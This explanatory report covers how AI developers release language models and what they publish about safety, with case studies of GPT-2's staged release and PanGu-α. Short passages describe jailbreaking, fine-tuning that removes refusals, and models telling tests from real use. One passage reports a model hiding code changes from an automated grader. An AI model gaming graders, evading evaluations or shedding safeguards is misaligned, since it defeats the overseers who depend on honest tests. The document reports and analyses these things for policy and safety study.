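# How AI developers differ in releasing language models and in what they say about safety

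## Ways of releasing a language model and the documents that go with it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce its own, such as answers, summaries and working computer code. Once training ends, the companies and institutes that build these models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China) must decide who can use the model and on what terms. They must also decide how much to publish about it, particularly about what could go wrong. Developers have no common standard for when to make a model freely available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish.

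### Weights and the scale of access

Most of what a developer can release or withhold is in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly against examples, which for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a large file. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at their original precision of two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and everyone else has to rely on someone who has the file.

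The usual source for the range of release options is *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, the main site where developers post open models. It describes six levels, from systems that only the developer can access to systems that anyone can download in full. The range has five steps when divided by what the developer still controls.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can change or undo |
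|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | All use, if it keeps logs | Everything |
| Restricted release | Vetted organisations or users | All use, if the model stays on its servers | Any user's access, on the same condition |
| Hosted access | Anyone who signs up | Requests, answers and accounts | The model, its filters, any user's access |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Download counts, but not use | Future versions only |
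| Open weights with data and code | Anyone with the hardware, who can also study or repeat the training | Download counts, but not use | Future versions only |

Staged release, which Solaiman also lists as a level, is a way of moving through the levels in the table. The developer widens access in steps and uses the time between them to look for harm. The plan can fail early if the weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI began by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

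A model that has not been released may still be in use inside the company that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed when staff give it work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or running evaluations. OpenAI has disclosed, for instance, that its researchers used its coding system Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. A faulty or compromised model used this way could introduce vulnerabilities into code or poison its successor's training data. The developer has full control over a model it deploys internally, but outsiders can see little of how it uses that control, and Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on internal deployment.

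Restricted release works best when the model never leaves the developer's servers, because the developer can then revoke access. Solaiman considers restriction unreliable once vetted users receive the weights, because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot fully monitor this sharing. She still counts restriction as a useful barrier.

Hosted access includes chatbots on a website or phone and the application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Some developers let API customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, without handing over the weights. Since every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can log it, screen it with separate filter programs, cap the number of requests, close an account, or correct the model for all users at once. These controls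 do not prevent all misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how users still extract harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, a practice known as jailbreaking. Hosted access also requires customers to send their data to the developer's servers, and the developer can change the model after they have built a product on it.

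### Why a developer cannot recall published weights

A copy of the weights works as well as the original, and running it requires no contact with the developer. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who stored a copy or finds one elsewhere can keep using it. A developer that discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

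Safeguards are easy to remove from a model whose weights have been released. A hosted model's filters are separate programs, and anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave them out. The model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but a small amount of further training can remove it. Özcan and colleagues add that users can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose, and that the standard tests often miss the damage. Developers can make a model more resistant before release by removing harmful material from its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Because released weights cross borders and nobody can recall them, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on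 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest.

Users value open weights because they can run and modify the model themselves, which is also largely why developers lose control of it. Researchers can study the model's internals, small groups can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and a hospital can keep patient data on its own machines. But in practice, only those who can buy or rent enough specialised chips can run the largest models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, even in compressed form, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 model, by contrast, runs on a personal computer.

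Most public releases include the weights but not the training data or code, so "open-weight" describes them better than the popular term "open source". Researchers also disagree about which models count as fully open. Solaiman classed BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the open, as fully open. Bengio and colleagues put it one step lower on the scale of openness because its licence restricts how people may use it.

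A licence sets the legal terms on which others may copy, change and use a developer's model. The standard open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache, deal mainly with copyright and redistribution. Some developers also forbid particular uses, either in the licence or in an acceptable-use policy. Such bans are hard to enforce once the weights are published. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

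A company that hosts its model has more ways to prevent misuse than one that offers its model for download, and it needs them. Anthropic's policy bans uses such as writing malware and spreading false information about how to vote. Anthropic (2026) tested its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 on 61 coding requests that break the policy, running each request ten times with the product's extra safeguards switched off. The model refused 84.3 percent of the time. For the rest, the company has to rely on filters and account closures, but a downloaded model comes with no one to operate them.

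### What developers publish about a model

The model card is the oldest of the documents in common use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany every released model. The proposal addressed uneven performance. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that the errors fell disproportionately on darker-skinned women. Customers could not know this before they used the product. The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as the groups of people for whom results may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The format dates from a time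 when a model usually did one thing, and the two sample cards covered a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments.

Model cards remain short. The median card among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face has 451 words, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular models there have in common. Its reviewers also read 18 popular cards closely, and 12 included material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

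The system card began as a supplement to the model card. Meta argued in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that a card for a single model doesn't show how a product uses the model, since the same image classifier may help remove harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. Its first system card explained how Instagram ranks a user's feed. OpenAI and Anthropic now use the name for a long report of the safety tests on a new model. In *System Card*, a blog note from May 2025, the software developer Simon Willison counted 120 pages in the one for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, nearly three times the length of its predecessor. Google calls its documents model cards. Since the title doesn't reliably show what a document contains, "safety report" is a more useful name for any document with safety test results that a developer publishes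 with a named model.

A technical report describes a model's design, training procedure, and scores on standard tests. Solaiman groups it with the components that help others replicate a system, and developers who withhold it may cite competition or misuse. The report can include safety results, but the format does not require them.

Each of these documents describes one model or system, whereas a safety framework is a standing policy of the company. In it, the developer names the severe risks it will test for, sets levels of danger, and commits to a response at each level. Under the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, the company does not release a model it rates "high" and stops developing one it rates "critical". OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks tie each level to required safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most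 of these commitments began as voluntary, though some jurisdictions now legally require parts of them. No standardised outside audit checks whether companies keep them.

A framework depends on tests that show which level a model has reached. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could do severe harm, for example by attacking computer systems, helping to build weapons or copying itself beyond its developer's control, while alignment evaluations measure whether it is inclined to do such harm. The distinction matters because even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if someone gives it harmful orders.

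The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a test of the first kind called "The Last Ones". It simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI runs a model through the simulation ten times and records how many steps it completes. The first model to finish, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model later finished in 6 of 10. A published result therefore applies to a particular version, and a developer can improve a model considerably without changing its name.

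Models released with open weights need an additional test because others can modify them after the developer has examined them. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned copies the way an attacker might and reported that even these stayed below its "high" threshold. Such results are hard to treat as proof of safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluation can miss a capability that the model has.

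### Openness and transparency

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article on a yearly index that scores companies on what they disclose, distinguishes "open" from "transparent", which people often use as synonyms. A model is open if its weights are publicly available, and a company is transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. The open developers in the index disclosed more on average than the closed ones, largely because of companies such as IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential publishers of weights, disclosed little. Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama 4 without a technical report.

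Anthropic does the reverse. It doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, but it publishes long and detailed test results. For example, it reports that when Claude Sonnet 5.5 had hidden code changes from an automated grader and was then asked to summarise its work, it mentioned them 96.2 percent of the time. Anthropic says much less about its training data, which it describes in a few sentences as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material.

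Open weights partly make up for a thin safety report, since outsiders can run dangerous-capability evaluations themselves. But outsiders cannot work out from the weights what the developer tested, what it found, or why it judged the release acceptable. A long safety report can tell them, but they must take the developer's word for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. They want independent auditors with access to confidential material, as in financial accounting.

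### State-linked developers

Some developers may not be entirely free to choose how they release a model. A state-linked developer is one that a government owns, funds or directs in substantial part, and these links give the government different kinds of power. A government that owns shares in a developer, or owns a whole public institute, can appoint the people in charge and through them decide what the developer releases, though it may also leave them alone. A government that funds a developer pays for salaries or computing time and may have no further say. For example, a university group that trains a model on a public supercomputer could well be free to publish the weights without asking anyone.

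Direction means that officials decide, by order or by contract, what the developer builds or who receives it. They can do this without owning shares. Direction affects a release most directly, but it is also the hardest link to establish from outside. Company registers list owners and grant announcements give amounts, but an official's instruction may leave no public record. Evidence of funding therefore does not show direction.

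A developer is not state-linked merely because it is subject to a country's laws. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, for example, bind both private firms and public institutes. They also cover both open and closed models, as Özcan and colleagues note. An ordinary sale to a government department does not make a developer state-linked either, unless the department pays for a substantial part of the developer's work or gains a say in what it builds.

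## GPT-2 in 2019: a release in stages for stated safety reasons

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it. AI researchers at the time usually published their trained models, and OpenAI had a strong record of doing so. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, or parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. When given an opening, the model continued it in the same style. In one sample, it turned two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story with an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards. Even on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable passage only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

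OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that others could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

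In his thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, Toby Shevlane found other motives too. A senior employee remembered generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and sending samples to colleagues, who grew more worried. But he also called the decision symbolic, arguing that if researchers did not change their publication habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready when it mattered. OpenAI also wanted to speak first. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the possible uses of their new model design.

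### Four versions in nine months

In its February post, OpenAI said it would discuss its strategy again in six months, but did not promise to release the larger versions. In May the company settled on a staged release, from the smallest version to the largest. The dates and sizes below come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process.

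| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

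Older accounts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, the figures OpenAI first used.

In May, OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version, saying that it was riskier than the smallest version but much less risky than the largest, and that many others could already train something similar. Meanwhile, it gave early access to the larger versions to research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The standard contract required partners to report on their work every four weeks and to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

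### What OpenAI learned between versions

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early experiment, for which a person picked out the better samples, 72 percent of one group of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In the same post, it announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version.

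By October, Kreps and McCain had run a second experiment without a person picking the stories, which was closer to how a spammer would work. Each of the three larger versions wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more readers. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that the author was not human.

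OpenAI cited the full model's small gain over the previous version as a reason to release it. One weakness of this reasoning is that it compares each version only with the one already public. A developer that always reasons this way can end up releasing a far more capable model through a series of small steps, none of which looks dangerous.

OpenAI estimated in August that a usable filter for machine-written text would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, and its own detectors fell short of that. It tested a simple detector, which compared word frequencies, on texts that were half human-written and half machine-written, so guessing would score 50 percent. The detector classified 88 percent correctly with text from the smallest version of GPT-2, but only 74 percent with text from the largest. The stronger detector that OpenAI published in November reached about 95 percent on the full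 model's text. If a 95 percent detector erred equally often on both kinds of text, a website that screened a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. Detection was also easy to evade. In one test, accuracy fell to 76 percent when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and left the detector unchanged.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code and no sign that they had the skill to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the February announcement. They acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminal groups were doing, though they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The absence of visible misuse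 is therefore decent evidence only about amateurs.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) to test what a determined group could do. The generated text mostly kept to the ideology and vocabulary of its source. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never mislabelled human writing, so even a few positive results from one account would give investigators grounds for suspicion.

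OpenAI also checked the model for bias and found, for example, that it usually portrayed a "criminal" as male. It published a model card in the format that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

### Replications before the full release

The first comparable model, Grover, came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI in late May. It specialised in fake news, and the project took about two months. The team published the training code and a detector but gave the largest generator only to researchers who asked for it by email. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, told Shevlane that withholding such models was the bigger danger because nobody could then study defences. He checked applicants by searching for their names online.

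In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone talked him out of it. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and Google had supplied most of the computing power for free. An hour's conversation with OpenAI did not change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risks of very advanced AI, then made a different argument, that GPT-2 itself would do little harm but researchers needed a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before someone built a dangerous system. Leahy gave up the plan. His decision made little practical difference, because the copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released, as *The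 Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) records.

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, two master's students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had no experience in language modelling, but they adapted Grover's code and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset from the description in its paper. Their model performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests and better than the 774-million version. Training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again donated, according to Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' *OpenGPT-2*. The rebuilt dataset stayed in use longer than the model, and in 2023 people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). In September 2019 the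 software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose users could specify the style of the text.

OpenAI's restraint kept a model of this quality off the internet for just over six months. That was longer than some critics expected (a New York University professor predicted a month or two) but ten weeks shorter than OpenAI had planned. Shevlane estimates the delay at four to seven months and calls the policy a partial success.

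By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy. Most groups able to break the embargo therefore kept to it, but one group that disagreed was enough to end it. The low cost of copying the model helped, as did Google, which wanted to show off its AI chips and, according to Gokaslan, asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. OpenAI's policy also encouraged copying, because the Grover team and the Brown students had both wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own models after failing to get the access they needed.

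Reproducing GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy retrained the smallest version for $20.

### The dispute over withholding the model

Many researchers took the February announcement for a publicity stunt. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) described a largely negative reaction among academics who work on language, who saw nothing new in the model and suspected OpenAI of using secrecy to generate hype. OpenAI had also briefed journalists before other scientists, which added to the suspicion. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had improved on the previous best result in a standard test by 0.8 points. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly warn that its model is dangerously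 new without also claiming a breakthrough.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that the evidence of danger was thin. OpenAI had hand-picked its samples, and one of them described unicorns with one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang also thought secrecy was the wrong defence against technology that deceives people. He argued that Photoshop did little damage to society because everyone knows photographs can be faked, and that people would learn the same about text. In his view, withholding the model would slow research and prevent others from checking OpenAI's results, and he asked the company to at least name a release date. After publication, one of GPT-2's developers told him he had linked to the wrong samples, which weakened part of his case. Zhang added a correction saying that the unselected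 texts were much closer in quality to the selected ones than he had thought.

Howard was undecided about the delay. He expected it to give people a few months to prepare, much as security researchers warn a software company before they publish a flaw. But he guessed that reproducing the model would cost around $100,000, which a foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford but most of the people trying to stop it could not.

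OpenAI replied partly by opening the larger versions to its four partners, releasing a quarter of a million sample texts from each model for others to study, and publishing its findings. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that open models had benefits as a defence, but answered that release also enables misuse and that no defence is perfect. They also accepted part of the argument that withholding the model was futile. They wrote that OpenAI could no longer rely on secrecy after describing the method and releasing the smaller versions, because motivated people could replicate the rest. Larger language models were already public when OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. OpenAI said it had kept to its stages anyway to give later developers a complete test case.

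The critics have the stronger argument about GPT-2 itself, since nobody documented serious harm from it in those nine months, even after full-size copies were available. The case for the delay is that it served as practice for stronger models. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, reflected on the decision in an essay that Willison (2024) discusses in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark compared predicting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. He warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, though he still wanted governments to monitor the technology.

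### What became a norm and what stayed open

Other companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face trained its own version of GPT-2 and promised not to release a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs withheld its larger models out of respect for its colleagues, though it said it thought they exaggerated the risk of fake news. Nvidia published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity. In early 2020, Google and Microsoft also withheld the weights of new language models. Whatever the companies' motives, a respectable laboratory could now withhold a model and cite safety, as developers did with far stronger models in 2026. OpenAI had also shown that a developer could let outsiders test a model before release and publish what they found.

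OpenAI never said in advance which results would make it stop. In August it wrote only that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, without saying how credible the generated text or how serious the misuse would have to be. Solaiman and colleagues themselves called for clearer ways to weigh such decisions. No one settled how long the stages should last, either. In 2023, Solaiman still found no standard time frame and noted that serious research on social effects can take from weeks to years.

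The developer also still had sole control over its release decisions. Before publishing CTRL, Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. The Partnership's staff supplied a list of questions about possible harms but made no recommendation, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed handing part of the decision to a neutral "staged release board". The board would choose who got early access, so that outside testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access to the developer's next model.

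## PanGu-α and the releases of other state-linked developers

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 and let people use it only through its API. In April 2021 a Chinese team described PanGu-α, whose largest version had about 200 billion parameters. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) wrote in *PanGu-α* that they built it because OpenAI limited access to GPT-3 and had trained it mainly on English text. Two years earlier, some researchers who could not get GPT-2 had also built their own models.

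The PanGu-α team came from Huawei (the telecommunications and chip company), Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory (PCNL) in Shenzhen. The laboratory is the clearest state link. Ding and Xiao's *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023) reports that a provincial-level government sponsors it. According to the project page, PCNL's *PanGu-α Introduction*, the laboratory led the team and the training ran on its "Cloud Brain II" computing platform. These links do not show that any official decided how to release the model.

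### What the team built and released

The team filtered nearly 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text, about two thirds of it from web pages and most of the rest from e-books. It trained three versions, with 2.6, 13 and 207 billion parameters, on a cluster of 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 processors. The largest version took up about 750 gigabytes, while an AI processor of the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. The team therefore split the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four, gave each group to a different server, and divided the calculations within each layer among that server's processors. Much of the paper explains how to do this efficiently.

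The team stopped training the largest version early, after it had been trained on only 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ding and Xiao attribute this to a shortage of computing power, and by their figures the run used about a fifth of the computation that went into GPT-3. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the model was still improving. They ran the standard tests only on the two smaller versions. For the largest, they measured how well it predicted unseen web text and presented samples of its output, such as a matching second line for a festive couplet. They judged about 90 percent of the samples acceptable in its best genres, which included poetry, dialogue and fiction.

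The team wrote in the paper that it was "seeking a proper way" to give research institutes and companies access, either by publishing the code and model or through an API. PCNL's page offers the weights of the 2.6- and 13-billion-parameter versions under the standard Apache 2.0 licence. It also lists the largest version, but without a download link. The laboratory's explanation is that the file runs to terabytes and that testing the model takes a lot of time and labour; it mentions no safety reason.

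The release of PanGu-α resembles the first months of GPT-2, when the smaller versions were public and the largest was not. OpenAI used those months to look for harm. PCNL wrote that it was releasing code and models "gradually", but did not give this as a reason.

### PanGu-α and GPT-3 compared

Zeng and colleagues do not discuss misuse or bias. They come closest in describing how they cleaned the data. They compiled 724 "sensitive words" by hand and removed documents containing more than three of them, because harmful or sensitive text "would mislead our generative model". They do not list the words, so readers cannot tell whether the filter removed obscenities, slurs or political content. They also did not check whether the finished model still produced harmful text. The paper's closing list of open problems includes the cost of running large models and the difficulty of training larger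 ones, but not how people might use them.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has a section on such questions. The PanGu-α team had read the paper, since they borrowed OpenAI's method for scoring document quality.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | PanGu-α (April 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest version | 175 billion parameters | 207 billion parameters |
| Training text | 570 gigabytes, mostly English | 1.1 terabytes, mostly Chinese |
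| Misuse | List of likely misuses, monitoring of forums, advice from threat analysts | No discussion |
| Bias | Tests for gender, race and religion | No discussion |
| Energy | Computation for training, electricity for use | Running cost, as an engineering problem |
| Access | Hosted, through an API | Open weights for the two smaller versions |

OpenAI had monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud, and had found no successful use of language models since GPT-2. Professional threat analysts saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups either. One obstacle was reliability, since a social media bot that writes nonsense one time in a hundred still needs a person to check its posts. OpenAI expected later models to overcome this.

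To test for bias, OpenAI gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" and measured which words were likely to follow. For 83 percent of 388 occupations, a male word was more likely than a female one. "Terrorism" was among the 40 words most strongly associated with Islam in GPT-3's output. The tests, which OpenAI called preliminary, did not reduce the bias, but the results gave customers warning of it. People who downloaded PanGu-α got no such warning, although they could run similar tests on the published weights.

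### What observers noticed

The first reactions were mostly about language and hardware. In issue 247 of his weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2021) wrote that the world now had two public models of this kind, "reflecting two different cultures". He singled out the Huawei processors as an example of "chiplomacy", his word for the politics of chips, but did not mention the missing discussion of risk.

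M6, a model that handles both images and text, came from the private company Alibaba and Tsinghua University. In March 2021, Clark had already noted in *Import AI 239* that the M6 paper did not discuss bias or ethics. He considered this unusual for papers of its type but typical of Chinese ones, and asked readers to send him counterexamples.

VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3*, published the week of the announcement, made a similar criticism of PanGu-α itself, pointing out that the team had not looked for the kinds of bias and toxicity that researchers had found in GPT-3. Maria Antoniak, a language researcher at Cornell University, told VentureBeat that the model's benefits and risks were similar to GPT-3's.

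VentureBeat also reported a concern that, given Huawei's ties to the Chinese government, models like PanGu-α could be used to discriminate against Uyghurs. It cited a *Washington Post* report that Huawei had tested face recognition software that could alert the authorities when a camera detected a Uyghur. That software is a different product, and VentureBeat did not report that anyone had used PanGu-α in this way. A misuse section like OpenAI's would not have addressed this concern, because it considers misuse by outsiders, not by the developer's own government.

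### Whether PanGu-α was typical

Ding and Xiao examined the impression that Chinese developers ignored ethical and governance issues, and cited Clark's remark about M6 as an example of it. They studied 26 large models that Chinese organisations released between 2020 and 2022, choosing the most significant by size and training computation, and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories. For 12 of the models, the paper or official announcement discussed at least some of these issues.

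Bias, misuse and environmental harm came up most often. The paper on Yuan 1.0, a model from the server maker Inspur, showed how a user could steer it into writing that women's social status depends on their fertility. The developers of M6-10T, a later and much larger version of M6, warned that such models could generate fake news. They had tried to remove hate speech, terrorism and pornography from the training data but admitted that some remained. They therefore recommended limiting access to models trained on anything other than commonly used public datasets.

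This disproves a general silence, but the criterion is easy to meet. A paper could count towards the 12 by discussing only the energy used in training, and Ding and Xiao warn against taking the language of such papers at face value. They also did not compare the papers with Western ones.

Access rules also varied. In January 2023, Ding and Xiao applied to use the four Chinese models and platforms that they found open to the public. Applicants had to describe their background and intended use for Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and for GLM-130B, a model from Tsinghua University, the company Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). BAAI's WuDao platform and Baidu's Wenxin platform had no comparable screening. The user agreements prohibited harmful content.

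The three state-sponsored laboratories in the review were BAAI, Zhejiang Lab and Peng Cheng Laboratory. BAAI, which the science ministry and the Beijing city government sponsor, was the most prominent. The Chinese government had traditionally paid for research through grants, but these laboratories often funded or built whole models. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 290*, contrasted this with the West, where private companies built most large models.

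State-sponsored developers did not always disclose even basic technical details. In 2021 BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, which VentureBeat's *China’s massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap* described as a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao found that the name covered several separate models, and that no paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

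### Huawei's later models, Falcon and sovereign models

Huawei has continued to train models on its own processors. By April 2025 it had used more than 8,000 of them to train a single model, according to Clark's *Import AI 409* (2025). A few months later it published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, and promised a smaller one, according to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*. Critics accused Huawei of building the model on a rival's work. Huawei's AI laboratory denied this and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025).

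Huawei released PanGu-α under Apache 2.0, but it released a later model, openPangu-R-72B-2512, under its own "openPangu" licence. Huawei says the new licence is intended to be permissive, and adds a disclaimer that it cannot guarantee the model's output. The disclaimer limits the company's responsibility but gives users no information about how the model behaved in tests.

These later models are weaker evidence about state links than PanGu-α, because Huawei released them itself, whereas PanGu-α came from a team under a public laboratory. Private Chinese companies have also moved towards open weights, so openness is a poor sign of state involvement. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their weights, and Baidu, which had kept its models closed, now publishes the weights of some flagship models, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes.

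Outside China, Falcon is a well-known state-linked example. It is a family of open-weight models from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mentions Falcon as a case where sovereign AI is framed as a national strategic necessity. The paper defines a sovereign model as one that domestic organisations develop with local data as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models, typically in line with a government's AI plans or with public money.

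Their study compared ten models in six languages, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 as non-sovereign baselines. It did not cover Falcon or Arabic. The researchers collected 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, and asked each model every question five times. Native speakers also judged longer answers and stories, and the researchers tried to jailbreak the models.

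Local models often scored lower than GPT-4o on questions about their own countries. On the Korean questions, HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored 72 percent and GPT-4o scored 88. Nordic-Llama3, from the Swedish national research centre AI Sweden, did worse on Norwegian questions than models from France and China. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was an exception, scoring highest on the Chinese questions with 85 percent to GPT-4o's 82.

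Chae and colleagues concluded that developers of sovereign models had often missed "even the most basic safety standards". They found no documented safety measures for two adaptations of Llama 3, Nordic-Llama3 and the Thai company SCBX's Typhoon. The technical reports for the models from Mistral, Alibaba, Naver and LG addressed safety, but the researchers doubted that the measures carried over to later versions.

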